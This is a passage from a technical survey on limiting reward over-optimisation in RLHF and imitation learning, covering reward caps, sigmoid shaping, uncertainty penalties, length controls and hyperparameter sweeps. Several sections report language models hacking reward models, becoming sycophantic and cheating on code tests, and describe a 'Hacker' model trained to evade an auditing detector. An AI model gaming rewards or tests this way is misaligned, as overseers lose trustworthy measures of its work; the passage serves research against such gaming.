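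Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, set the width from the demonstrations alone. They start with a neural network whose weights are random and fixed, and train another network to reproduce its outputs on the expert's state-action pairs. The squared error L between the two is small for pairs like the expert's and usually larger elsewhere. The reward is

exp(−σ₁L),

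so L plays the part of the squared distance, and a larger σ₁ makes the region narrower. They choose σ₁ so that most demonstrated pairs score close to 1.

This prevents a region that is too narrow but not one that is too wide, because σ₁ = 0 gives every pair a reward of exactly 1. Taking the largest σ₁ that passes is a reasonable way to complete the rule. Held-out demonstrations are also better for the test, since the error on the training pairs is artificially small. Suppose 95% of held-out pairs have an error below 0.02 and should score at least 0.9. The largest σ₁ that achieves this is about 5.3, which gives a pair with an error of 0.5 a score of 0.07.

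The rule assumes that the demonstrations cover most of the good behaviour. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) found that performance suffers when demonstrations are few. But if the expert occasionally takes each possible action and there is enough data, every state-action pair counts as expert behaviour and the reward is flat.

Even a width that suits the demonstrations may not suit the policy at the start of training. With four demonstrations per simulated robotics task, Random Expert Distillation roughly matched or beat adversarial imitation on four of five tasks. But on HalfCheetah and Ant, it had to start from a policy already trained to copy the expert's actions directly. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues suspect that the changing reward in adversarial methods encourages exploration better than a fixed one. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World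 Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) likewise warns of trouble when the initial policy is far from the expert. Its method also estimates the distribution of the policy's own behaviour, which encourages exploration early in training.

For a driving task, Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues added a penalty with a sharp boundary. It applies only if the reward in an episode's final state is below a fraction σ₃ of the average reward on the demonstrations. The penalty is σ₂ times that average, so σ₃ sets where it applies and σ₂ sets its strength. Trained from one human demonstration, their agent drove an average distance of 4,825 out of a possible 7,485 before colliding, compared with 795 for adversarial imitation. They also looked at the states that received almost no reward and found that these were collisions or near-collisions. A person who can recognise danger can make that check without a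 true reward.

### Caps and sigmoids on high rewards

The simplest cap on a reward r learned from preferences replaces it with min(r, c), so every output with a reward above c receives c. In the three-output example, A, B and C have learned rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. As β approaches 0, a cap has the following effect.

| Cap c | Outputs tied for the highest reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
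| 0.48 or below | A, B and C | 0.743 |
| between 0.48 and 0.62 | A and C | 0.880 |
| above 0.62 | C | 0.400 |

When A and C tie, the policy keeps their initial odds of 49 to 2, so it nearly always produces A. No value of β does as well without a cap. But a cap of 0.63 does nothing useful, and one below 0.48 removes everything the reward model got right. The learned rewards alone don't show where the useful range ends.

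In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried several caps while training the small open language model Gemma2-2B with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Lower caps reduced the learned reward and raised the win rate, or how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect.

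Their own method replaces the cap with a gradual one:

shaped reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))),

where r_ref is the learned reward of an answer from the reference policy to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the predicted probability that a rater prefers the new answer to the reference answer. Going from 0 to 1 point above the reference adds 0.23 to the shaped reward, while going from 5 to 6 points adds only 0.004.

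Changing the centre of the sigmoid moves the boundary. Policies start close to the reference, so centring on r_ref puts them where the curve is steepest. If the centre is far too low, the policy starts on the flat upper part and learns slowly. Fu and colleagues tested a centre that was too high, using a steeper curve centred 3 points above the reference. Its slope is about 0.0004 at the starting point and 0.75 at the centre. Early win rates were low, and later in training the learned reward rose while the win rate fell.

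A boundary calculated from the policy's recent rewards can also fail, because it rises as the policy exploits the reward model. One method, for example, clipped rewards to within a standard deviation of their running mean, so a higher mean raises the cap. After one pass through the prompts, Fu and colleagues measured these length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions.

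| Shaping | Win rate |
|---|---|
| none | 0.1% |
| clip to running mean ± one standard deviation | 0.0% |
| log of a sigmoid centred on the 85th percentile of reference rewards | 47.6% |
| rescale between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| sigmoid centred on the reference answer | 70.8% |

It isn't clear how much of the sigmoid's advantage comes from its shape. Scaling the reward down is equivalent to strengthening the penalty, and the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so the same β restrains the policy at least four times as strongly as it does with raw scores. Rescaling between the running minimum and maximum also makes large rewards smaller, without flattening the top, and it performed almost as well as the sigmoid. But an uncentred sigmoid has the same maximum slope and did much worse, so where the sigmoid is centred also matters.

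Fu and colleagues attribute much of the sigmoid's benefit to its effect on the critic, a network that predicts returns and becomes unstable when rewards are large. Their results fit this explanation, since the sigmoid helped less under GRPO, which has no critic. Under GRPO, the final win rate on Llama 3.1 8B was about 62% with the sigmoid and 52% without it, but on Qwen3-4B it was about 81% with the sigmoid and 84% without it.

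Centring on a reference answer needs no true reward, and one reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten. The method assumes that the reference answer is a sensible benchmark and that the reward model compares nearby answers correctly. In the experiments, the reward model's predicted preference tracked the judge's win rate up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a reward 1.4 points above the reference answer's, and became unreliable beyond that. A cap at 0.8 would be a natural choice for this reward model, but finding that number required an outside judge. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that how quickly the curve should flatten is an open question.

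### Thresholds on reward-model uncertainty

A cap treats all high scores as suspect, including correct ones. An alternative is to penalise only answers whose score is uncertain. A simple version trains several reward models on the same comparisons, takes the standard deviation u of their scores for an answer, and uses

average score − λ × max(0, u − τ).

The threshold τ sets how much the reward models can disagree before a penalty applies, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose five models all score one answer at about 2, but score another at 5, 5, 4, 1 and 0. The second answer has a higher average, 3, but a standard deviation of 2.1. With λ = 1 and τ = 0.5, the penalty is 2.1 − 0.5 = 1.6, which lowers the second answer's reward to 1.4, so the safer first answer wins. With τ = 2, the penalty is only 0.1, and the second answer still wins with a reward of 2.9.

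If τ is too low, the penalty applies to almost anything new, including real improvements, and the policy stays close to the training data. Setting τ too high leaves uncertain answers unpenalized. One way to choose τ without the true reward is to use a high percentile, perhaps the 95th, of u on held-out answers from the preference data. This assumes that the reward models judge those answers accurately and that disagreement between the models indicates error.

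The assumption about disagreement is the weaker one. In their review of earlier work, Fu and colleagues note that using a group of reward models reduces over-optimisation, but the models can share errors. In the three-output example, if every model had learned the spurious feature, all of them would give C a score of 0.64. Then u would be zero, and no threshold would exclude C. These thresholds protect against errors that vary with the random seed but offer little protection against a bias in the preference data.

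### Length ranges

Longer answers often get higher learned rewards without being better, so many developers add a length penalty. One common form is

−λ × clip((L − L₀)/w, 0, 1),

where L is the answer's length, and clip limits the fraction to between 0 and 1. The penalty starts at L₀ and grows over the next w tokens. If L₀ is too low, the policy drops useful content, and if it is too high, padding goes unpunished. No single L₀ suits both a one-line question and a request for a short story.

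Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, calculate the boundary separately for each prompt. Their method works with group-based algorithms such as GRPO, which encourage answers with a positive advantage, meaning a learned reward above the group average. The boundary L_ref is the average length of these better answers. Any of them shorter than L_ref gets a bonus of λ times

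h = clip((L_ref − L)/L_ref, 0, c) / c.

With c = 0.5 and L_ref = 1,000 tokens, an answer of 900 tokens has h = 0.2, one of 500 tokens or fewer has h = 1, and one of 1,200 tokens has h = 0. The cut-off c mattered little because fewer than 1% of the answers that earned a bonus reached it. Below the cut-off, only the ratio λ/c matters, so tuning both is unnecessary.

Restricting the length term to better answers prevents it from outweighing the quality score. An earlier method, GR³, penalizes length in every answer by dividing each reward by 1 + αL/L̄, where L is the answer's length and L̄ is the group's average length. Suppose one answer scores 0.60 with 2,000 tokens and another scores 0.55 with 1,000. With α = 0.3, their rewards become 0.43 and 0.46, so training discourages the better answer. On stored answers, Weng and colleagues found that GR³ reversed the sign of 11.7% of advantages when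 rewards were graded, but only 0.3% when they converted the same rewards to pass or fail.

They also adapt the strength to the spread of rewards in each group:

λ = b_max × s_all − (b_max − b_min) × s₊.

Here s_all is the gap between the group's highest reward and its 25th percentile, and s₊ is the range of rewards among the better answers. If the algorithm divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, it divides λ by it too. With b_min = 0.3, b_max = 0.6 and s_all = 0.5, the strength is 0.27 when the better answers' rewards span 0.1, and 0.18 when they span 0.4. Brevity therefore counts for more when the better answers have similar rewards.

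On Qwen3-4B, the full method shortened answers by 32.4% and achieved 102.0% of the quality gain from training without length control, measured on three benchmarks. A fixed λ of 0.183, the average of the adaptive values, achieved 82.0% of the gain with slightly less shortening. The adaptive rule uses only learned rewards and lengths, so it relies on the spread of learned rewards reflecting real differences in quality, but a noisy reward model also produces a spread. The method also never reverses an advantage, so it preserves the learned reward's mistakes about which answers are better.

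Someone still has to choose b_min and b_max, and checks that use only the learned reward may not help. GR³ has such a check for α, which requires that an answer of average length with the group's top reward still score at least the group's average after rescaling. The advice is to use the largest α that passes in nearly every group. Weng and colleagues tested values from 0.1 to 0.6, and all of them passed in at least 99.9% of groups, so following the advice would have meant choosing 0.6, the value that preserved the least of the quality gain. The share preserved fell from 94% at 0.1 to 45% at 0.6, while the reduction in length grew from 17% to 49%.

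### Why learned shaping weights need the true reward

Some methods learn the strength of the shaping term for each state and action. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, train the policy on r + z × f, where r is the true reward, f is the designer's shaping term and z is a weight that depends on the state and action. This is the lower level of a two-level problem. The upper level adjusts z so that the resulting policy earns as much true reward as possible, following the gradient

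E[gradient of log π(s, a) × Q(s, a)].

The gradient is with respect to the parameters of z, and Q(s, a) is the expected true return after action a in state s. In the pole-balancing task, the true reward is −1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise. This reward is rarely informative, but the program can always compute it and so can estimate Q. Without a computable true reward, the program cannot estimate Q, so the upper level has no objective to maximise.

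Using the learned reward in place of the true reward would undo the correction. Suppose a designer adds a penalty on output C in the three-output example. C has the highest learned reward, so the upper level can raise its score by reducing the penalty's weight to zero. Hu and colleagues present their algorithms' ability to ignore harmful shaping terms, or even turn them into helpful ones, as a strength. But under a flawed learned reward, a term that stops the policy from exploiting the flaw counts as harmful.

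## Plotting strength against performance

Every method so far leaves at least one strength to choose, such as the penalty strength β or the weight λ on a length penalty. People usually choose it by training at several strengths and plotting the results. The best setting would be at the peak of the curve if the vertical axis showed the true reward, but when the true reward is unavailable, you can only plot a stand-in, which may peak at a different strength.

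### Running the sweep

Vary one setting and hold the others fixed, including the reward scale if the setting is β.

Successive values of β should differ by a constant factor. If five values were evenly spaced from 0.01 to 1, the earlier estimate of σ²/(2β²) nats, with σ = 1, would put four optima within 8 nats of the reference policy and the fifth 5,000 nats away.

A run at zero strength is worth including because it shows what happens without the term. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many answers. At a low learning rate, the 1-billion-parameter model improved on its starting point, but a run with the bonus set to zero did about as well, so the improvement is little evidence for the bonus. A logarithmic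 axis can't show zero, so that run needs a separate position at one end.

The sweep should also include a value that is clearly too strong, because if the best result is at the edge of the sweep, the real peak may lie outside it. When β is too strong, the policy barely moves, and a β of zero gives the most optimisation. Other settings work the opposite way, such as n in best-of-n sampling, where a program draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. A larger n therefore means more optimisation.

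Strong optimisation can also expose errors that weaker optimisation rarely reaches. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) built learned rewards that were wrong only about the highest-scoring answers. If the reward is wrong about the top 5% of answers, a single sampled answer has a 5% chance of being one of them. The chance rises to 40% for the best of 10 and 92% for the best of 50, so a sweep that stopped at the best of 3 would mostly miss the problem.

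Each setting needs several random seeds. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) varied β for PPO and a new algorithm on Pythia 1B. A weaker penalty should give a higher learned reward at a larger KL divergence, but even their smoothed curves went up and down, which they attributed mostly to noise. Each run took about five hours on four A100 GPUs, and they could not run many repeats. At that rate, six settings with three seeds each would take 360 GPU-hours. Repeating only one or two of the middle settings would take less compute, and their spread could serve as a rough error bar for the rest. If runs at the same setting have a standard deviation of s, a gap of less than about 1.6s between two three-seed averages is weak evidence of a real difference.

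Two plots are useful, each with one point per run. Plotting performance against the setting is necessary for picking a value. Plotting it against the measured KL divergence shows how far each policy moved. When training stops short of the optimum, the setting alone doesn't determine that distance. Averaging log π(y) − log π₀(y) over answers sampled from the trained policy on held-out prompts gives an estimate of the divergence. For a language model, this difference is a sum over the tokens of each answer, so the average length is worth recording too.

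### What can go on the vertical axis

Training already computes the learned reward, and a rise in it shows that the optimiser is working, but it can't identify the best β, as shown earlier. A high learned reward is also weak evidence of quality. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 good answers with 500 that exploited the reward model, all chosen for learned rewards above 0.85. The learned reward averaged 0.91 for the good answers and 0.89 for the others. When GPT-4 judged the same answers from their text, the averages were 0.78 and 0.34.

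A second reward model, trained on comparisons that the first never used, is a better check. If both scores rise, the improvement does not come only from random errors in the first model. If the first score keeps rising while the second falls, the policy is probably over-optimising. The check is stronger if the second model also starts from a different base model and learns from different annotators, since otherwise the two may make the same mistakes.

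A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge, comparing each answer with a fixed reference answer. A rising win rate shows that the judge picks the newer answers more often, perhaps only because they are longer or sound more confident. Judges can favour whichever answer comes first, so Brown and colleagues presented each pair in both orders. They used 32 prompts per dataset, which gave 64 judgements for each value of β. If those judgements were independent, a win rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. If the two orders always produced the same verdict, there would be only 32 independent judgements and the margin would be about 17 points.

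The human win rate is usually the closest of these measures to the true reward, provided people can tell which answer is better. It measures what people prefer, and they too can mistake fluency for accuracy. The main obstacle is the cost of collecting enough comparisons. If two settings have win rates near 50% that differ by 5 points, each setting needs about 800 comparisons for the gap to reach two standard errors. Most teams will therefore have to draw the curve with a cheaper measure and collect human judgements at only a few points on it.

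### Experiments with a gold reward

The rise and fall of the true reward is familiar mainly because of the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, who could plot the gold reward directly. They measured distance from the reference policy as d = √KL and fitted one formula for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b·log d)

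The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, best-of-n peaks at d = 5 (25 nats), and the gain has fallen to zero by 100 nats. Gao and colleagues found that the constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, but they found no equally clear pattern for the amount of preference data.

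In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues proposed a law for how much gold reward a policy can gain. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and the average gain over the reference policy has two limits. The first is that a policy that has moved K nats from the reference can gain at most σ√(2K), which is 2σ at 2 nats and 4σ at 8. The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about the quality of any others. If a fraction p of all answers are candidates for a given prompt, the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The lower limit applies, so the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K).

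This formula describes a rise followed by a plateau, with no fall. In the construction that nearly reaches the limit, the learned reward is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons, and optimising it harder never lowers the expected gold reward. Within this theoretical model, a fall therefore means that the reward model is not making the best use of its data.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward each reward model reached. For the smallest reward model, they fitted a constant plus a multiple of each of four functions.

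| Function of M | Share of variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The gain clearly grows much more slowly than √M, but these data aren't enough to tell whether it grows as √log M or log M. With the two larger reward models and noise-free labels, √log M fitted significantly better. Drawing the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model changed 33.6% of them and lowered the R² for √log M to between 0.947 and 0.963. With these labels, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest model. Replacing best-of-n with the reweighting formula for the optimal policy gave similar results.

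If the law is right, more data helps only slowly. The 500-fold increase in comparisons in this experiment multiplies √log M by 1.4. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also contained more prompts, and the smallest covered only two. The results therefore can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied ones. The gold reward was also used to choose the best n for each reward model, which a user without it could not do. Finally, the experiments trained no policies, and best-of-n with 8,192 answers corresponds to only about 8 nats, whereas Ono and colleagues' reinforcement learning run peaked at around 100 nats.

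### When the curve can have only one peak

A few points are enough to bracket a peak if the curve has only one. Khalaf and colleagues give conditions under which, they claim, the average true reward either moves in a single direction or turns exactly once. They replace each learned reward with its percentile u among the reference policy's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. At strength θ, the method returns answers whose percentiles have density p_θ(u). The theorem requires three things:

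1. If θ₂ is greater than θ₁, the ratio p_θ₂(u)/p_θ₁(u) strictly increases with u. Stronger optimisation therefore always shifts probability towards higher learned rewards.
2. The derivative of log p_θ(u) with respect to θ is continuous in u and strictly increases with it.
3. The true reward, as a function of u, is bounded and never negative.

Best-of-n meets the first two conditions. Its density is nuⁿ⁻¹, so the ratio is a constant times a positive power of u, and the derivative is 1/n + log u. The optimal policy under a KL penalty also meets them, with 1/β as the strength. A policy partway through training may not meet them, because training steps aren't guaranteed to shift probability so evenly.

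The theorem allows four shapes. Khalaf and colleagues use the slope of the true reward at the two ends of the learned reward's range to determine which one occurs.

| Shape of the curve | Slope at the lowest learned rewards | Slope at the highest learned rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | upward or flat | upward or flat |
| Rise, then fall ("reward hacking") | upward | downward |
| Fall, then rise ("reward grokking") | downward | upward |
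| Immediate decline | downward or flat | downward or flat |

The theorem claims too much as it stands, because a bounded true reward can produce more than one turn. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 30th and 70th percentiles of learned reward and between the 99th and 99.9th, and 0 for all others. Best-of-n then gives these averages:

| n | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
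| Average true reward | 0.409 | 0.418 | 0.114 | 0.539 | 0.368 |

The curve turns three times. A sweep from 1 to 10 would find a peak at 2 and miss the higher values beyond it. The proof fails because it applies a result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with θ. For best-of-n and for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, the conclusion still holds if the true reward has at most one turning point as the learned reward increases. This is plausible when a reward model is right about most answers and wrong about the most extreme ones, but less plausible when answers exploit several errors, each at its own level of learned reward.

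The slope at the lowest learned rewards is also an unreliable guide to how a sweep begins. Suppose the true reward climbs from 0 to 1 over the bottom tenth of learned rewards and falls back to 0 over the rest. According to the table, the average true reward should rise and then fall, but it drops from 0.50 at n = 1 to 0.37 at n = 2. The initial direction depends on all of the reference policy's answers. For a KL penalty, it is given by the sign of the covariance between true and learned reward, as derived earlier. The slope at the highest learned rewards is more useful, because very strong optimisation ends up there.

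Even a curve with one peak can be hard to sample. Beigi and colleagues plotted learned reward and true performance over training time for Llama 3.1 8B on three tasks. With length bias, performance peaked early and then declined. When the reward model favoured agreeing with the user, reward and performance rose together for a long time before separating, so a short run would have shown no problem. In programming tasks, performance suddenly fell below that of the starting model once the policy learned to exploit the tests. A sweep over strength carries the same risk, because widely spaced settings could easily miss such a sudden drop.

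### A published sweep with several measures

Beigi and colleagues also ran a sweep and reported several outcomes at each strength. Their method first trains a "Hacker" model to earn a high learned reward without being caught by an "Auditor", a classifier that looks for exploitation in the reward model's internal activations. The trained Auditor then lowers the reward for suspicious answers while the final policy trains. The sweep varies λ, the weight on avoiding detection in the Hacker's training, which affects the final policy only by changing what the Auditor learns.

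| λ | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness | Cheating on code tests (%) | Problems solved at first attempt (%) | Auditor's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43.0 | 76.5 | 29.6 | 36.8 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 38.9 | 78.4 | 21.7 | 38.1 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 | 35.8 | 76.9 | 17.9 | 37.2 | 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 34.9 | 73.9 | 17.5 | 35.8 | 0.82 |

The sycophancy test checks whether a model keeps a correct answer when the user disagrees. AUC is the probability that the Auditor rates a random genuine answer above a random exploitative one.

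As λ rises from 0.1 to 0.7, sycophancy falls from 43.0% to 35.8%, while helpfulness peaks at 78.6 at λ = 0.5 and then drops. Sycophancy is lowest at λ = 1.0, and the Auditor's AUC is best at 0.7. Beigi and colleagues chose 0.5. Raising λ from there to 1.0 would reduce sycophancy by another 1.5 points but lower helpfulness by 4.7 points, so their choice seems sensible unless sycophancy matters much more than helpfulness.

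Some of the gaps are too small to take seriously. The AUC differs by only 0.01 among the top three settings and helpfulness differs by 0.2 between λ = 0.3 and 0.5, but the table has no error bars. It also has no row for λ = 0, so it doesn't show whether the detection term helps at all.

The best strength can also differ between tasks. A separate setting controls how severely the Auditor cuts the reward of suspicious answers. Raising it from zero at first improved both honesty and usefulness. The best value was 2 for sycophancy and length, and 3 for programming. A plot averaged over all three tasks would hide this difference.

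### Where KL divergence fails as an axis

KL divergence doesn't measure whether the policy has improved. In Çağatan and Akgün's Pythia experiments with an entropy bonus, the KL divergence of the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models grew steadily without an immediate collapse. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised severely at similar divergences. It did so at all six bonus strengths and at learning rates as low as 5 × 10⁻⁸, and never beat its starting point. A KL budget taken from the smallest model would therefore have failed on the middle one. Model size doesn't predict the right budget either, since the largest model behaved like the smallest.

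These were single-seed runs on one summarisation task, so chance may explain part of the odd pattern. They also used an entropy bonus without a KL penalty, and unlike the penalty, the bonus doesn't pull the policy back as it drifts. Runs with a KL penalty stayed stable even at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. At that learning rate, all three models over-optimised with the bonus, whatever its strength. A plot of performance against bonus strength would have shown bad results throughout, because the learning rate was the setting that needed changing.

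KL divergence is also unsuitable for comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n to reach similar rewards, so 10 nats from one method is not equivalent to 10 nats from the other. KL divergence works best for comparing runs that share a model, a task and a training method. A change in any of these calls for a new sweep. Other signals, such as unusual activations inside the reward model, may show which way a policy has moved.

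### Plateaus and peaks that depend on the judge

If the reward model used for scoring is biased, the curve can level off while true quality falls. Suppose that weakening the penalty by one step makes the answers longer and lowers their true quality by 0.3 points. If a second reward model adds 0.3 points for the extra length, the score it gives doesn't change. A third model trained on the same preferences would probably give similar scores, which might look like confirmation.

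This kind of error seems to occur in practice. Beigi and colleagues tested an earlier defence that finds exploitative answers by looking for disagreement between reward models. Llama 3.1 8B still cheated on 36.4% of programming tasks under that defence, compared with 18.4% under their own. They attribute the gap to biases that the reward models all learned from the same training data. Researchers can check for a shared bias by holding the suspected feature fixed, for instance by comparing only answers of similar length, but this works only for features they think to check.

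A judge's bias can also move the peak. Take the best-of-n formula with a = 1 and b = 0.1, so that the true reward peaks at 25 nats with a value of 2.5. Suppose the judge's score also rises with some irrelevant feature that becomes more common as optimisation increases, and that this adds 0.4d. The judge's curve is then d(1.4 − 0.1d), which has the same shape but peaks at 49 nats, where the true reward has fallen to 2.1. A clear peak in the judge's scores therefore isn't evidence that the true reward peaks at the same setting.

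Two measures may also disagree about whether two algorithms differ at all. In the comparison of PPO with the new algorithm by Brown and colleagues, the curves of learned reward against KL divergence were nearly the same, but the judge, GPT-4o mini, preferred the new algorithm's answers at every value of β on both datasets. Perhaps those answers are better in a way that the reward model can't detect, or perhaps they have a style that this judge favours. The 64 judgements per setting, with their wide intervals, are not enough to tell which. A different judge, or a few dozen human comparisons, would help more than further runs with the same two measures.

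### A worked example with invented numbers

In this invented sweep, a team trains a summarisation model at five values of β, with three seeds each. They score the results with the learned reward, a second reward model trained on separate comparisons, and a model judge that compares 200 summaries per setting with human-written ones.

| β | KL (nats) | Average length (tokens) | Learned reward | Second reward model | Judge's win rate |
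|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 38 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 41 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 64% |
| 0.03 | 25 | 46 | 2.3 | 1.5 | **68%** |
| 0.01 | 70 | 63 | 3.0 | **1.7** | 61% |
| 0 | 190 | 110 | **4.1** | 0.9 | 38% |

The learned reward selects β = 0, the second reward model selects 0.01 and the judge selects 0.03.

β = 0 is the easiest to reject, because both of the other measures fall sharply there. β = 1 is also a poor choice, since the policy has hardly moved and every measure improves at 0.1.

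That leaves three values. Summaries are 37% longer at 0.01 than at 0.03, which could explain why the second reward model's score rises while the judge's win rate falls. The team can test this by comparing summaries of similar length from the two settings. If the second reward model no longer scores the 0.01 summaries higher, length was probably the cause, and the team can rule out 0.01.

The judge's win rates for β = 0.03 and β = 0.1 differ by 4 points, which is too small a gap to show which setting is better, because with 200 comparisons at each setting its standard error is nearly 5. The best use of a small budget would be human comparisons of these two settings. If there is no budget, β = 0.1 is the more cautious choice. Based on the judge's figures, its win rate is about 4 points lower if 0.03 is really better, but it keeps the policy further from the region where the win rate collapses.

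## Scoring configurations against demonstrations

When the learned reward comes from demonstrations, a team can also use them to compare configurations, by measuring how closely each trained policy matches the demonstrator. This needs no true reward, but the several measures of closeness often disagree. Hussenot and colleagues compared these measures on tasks with a known reward, which served as the gold reward.

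### How the 2021 study simulated tuning

The study used nine simulated control tasks. Five come from the OpenAI Gym benchmark, where a simulated body (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant or Humanoid) learns to move. The other four come from the Adroit benchmark, where a robot hand turns a pen, moves an object, opens a door or hammers a nail. Each Gym task had 11 demonstrations for training and each Adroit task had 20, with 5 more held out per task.

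Three algorithms learned from these demonstrations. Behavioural cloning trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each demonstrated state, without a learned reward. Adversarial imitation uses the discriminator-based reward described at the start. Primal Wasserstein imitation learning (PWIL) uses reinforcement learning to reduce an upper bound on how far the agent's states and actions are from the expert's.

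For each algorithm and task, the researchers trained 100 random configurations with five seeds each, for a total of 13,500 agents. The adversarial imitation configurations varied in settings such as reward scale (from 0.01 to 1), discount factor, learning rates and the reward formula.

They then simulated 100 practitioners for each pair. Each received a random 25 of the 100 configurations and kept the agent with the best selection score. The researchers looked up that agent's true return only after this selection, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the demonstrator's average.

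### What each score measures

**Action error** is the average squared difference between the policy's action and the expert's in the demonstrated states, with each action coordinate rescaled to between −1 and 1. Computing it doesn't require running the policy, so it doesn't measure where the policy's own actions would lead. A policy with a 1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake at each step may have a tiny average action error, but it has only a 0.7% chance of getting through 500 steps without one.

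**State distance** is the Wasserstein distance between the states the agent visits and those in the demonstrations. If both sets have the same number of states, it is

minimum over all pairings of the average ‖x − y‖,

where x is a state the agent visited and y is the demonstrated state paired with it. For example, if the expert's states are 0, 1 and 2 and the agent's are 0, 1 and 5, the best pairing has gaps of 0, 0 and 3, so the distance is 1. Hussenot and colleagues rescaled each coordinate to a standard deviation of 1 and used a faster approximation called the Sinkhorn algorithm. The score ignores the agent's actions and the order of the states.

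**Random network distillation** uses the same kind of networks as Random Expert Distillation, with f as the fixed random one and g as the one that learns to copy it. Hussenot and colleagues score a state s as

exp(−‖f(s) − g(s)‖),

so an error of 0.1 gives 0.90 and an error of 2 gives 0.14. This measures whether each visited state resembles a demonstrated one, but not whether the agent visits all the others. An agent that stands still in the expert's opening pose could score close to 1. Its state distance would be large, because most of the demonstrated states would have no close match.

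**Learned return** is the total learned reward over an episode. Behavioural cloning has no learned reward, so this score applies only to the other two algorithms.

### Which scores chose good agents

State distance did best for all three algorithms. When the simulated practitioners used it to choose both the algorithm and its configuration, the average true return was close to the demonstrator's on both benchmarks. Action error did worse, though configurations chosen with it still earned at least 75% of the demonstrator's return for some combinations of algorithm and task. Random network distillation worked well on the Gym tasks but not on Adroit. Hussenot and colleagues suggest it may need adapting for tasks whose starting states vary more.

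They also checked the scores on policies spread evenly over the range of true returns. State distance was best at ranking these policies and at separating those that earned more than 75% of the demonstrator's return from the rest.

The learned return performed poorly, usually worse than action error. In adversarial imitation the discriminator changes throughout training, so the same learned return can mean different things in different runs. The return's scale also depends on the configuration. The sweep included three reward formulas: log D, −log(1 − D) and the sum of the two. If the discriminator outputs D = 0.5 at each of 1,000 steps, these formulas give returns of −693, 693 and 0 for identical behaviour.

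Selecting by learned return can fail even when every configuration uses the same reward formula. With −log(1 − D), a discriminator that has learned nothing and always outputs 0.5 gives a reward of 0.69 per step, while a better one that rates the same behaviour at 0.1 gives only 0.11. Selection would then favour the configuration with the worse discriminator. For PWIL on Adroit, Hussenot and colleagues suspect a different cause, that the upper bound it minimises is not tight.

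It made little difference whether they computed a score on training or held-out demonstrations, so they suggest that using all the demonstrations for training may be better. Behavioural cloning scored by action error calls for more caution, because it directly minimises that error on the training demonstrations.

Early stopping helped when the score was reliable. The researchers evaluated every agent 20 times during training, so a practitioner could also choose a partly trained agent. When state distance was the score, this almost always raised the true return, unless the task was already nearly solved, and it helped PWIL on Adroit in particular. With a less reliable score, early stopping could make the result worse because it adds candidates that may wrongly score well.

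Selecting configurations by their true return overestimated performance most clearly on Adroit, where all three algorithms did much better with configurations chosen this way than with those chosen by the other scores. Behavioural cloning on the pen task was one of the cases in which agents beat their demonstrator.

Later studies also selected configurations on the true return. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) evaluated each training run ten times and chose the configuration with the highest average reward at any evaluation. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) is more informative because it estimates the performance to expect from the best of a fixed number of random configurations. This estimate shows how much tuning an algorithm needs, but picking the best configuration still requires measuring true performance.

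### Scores that match a training loss

Behavioural cloning is trained to minimise action error, so when the practitioners used action error to choose among the three algorithms, they got results similar to behavioural cloning's, even on tasks where another algorithm was better. The partly trained models with the lowest action error all came from behavioural cloning, although they were clearly not the best.

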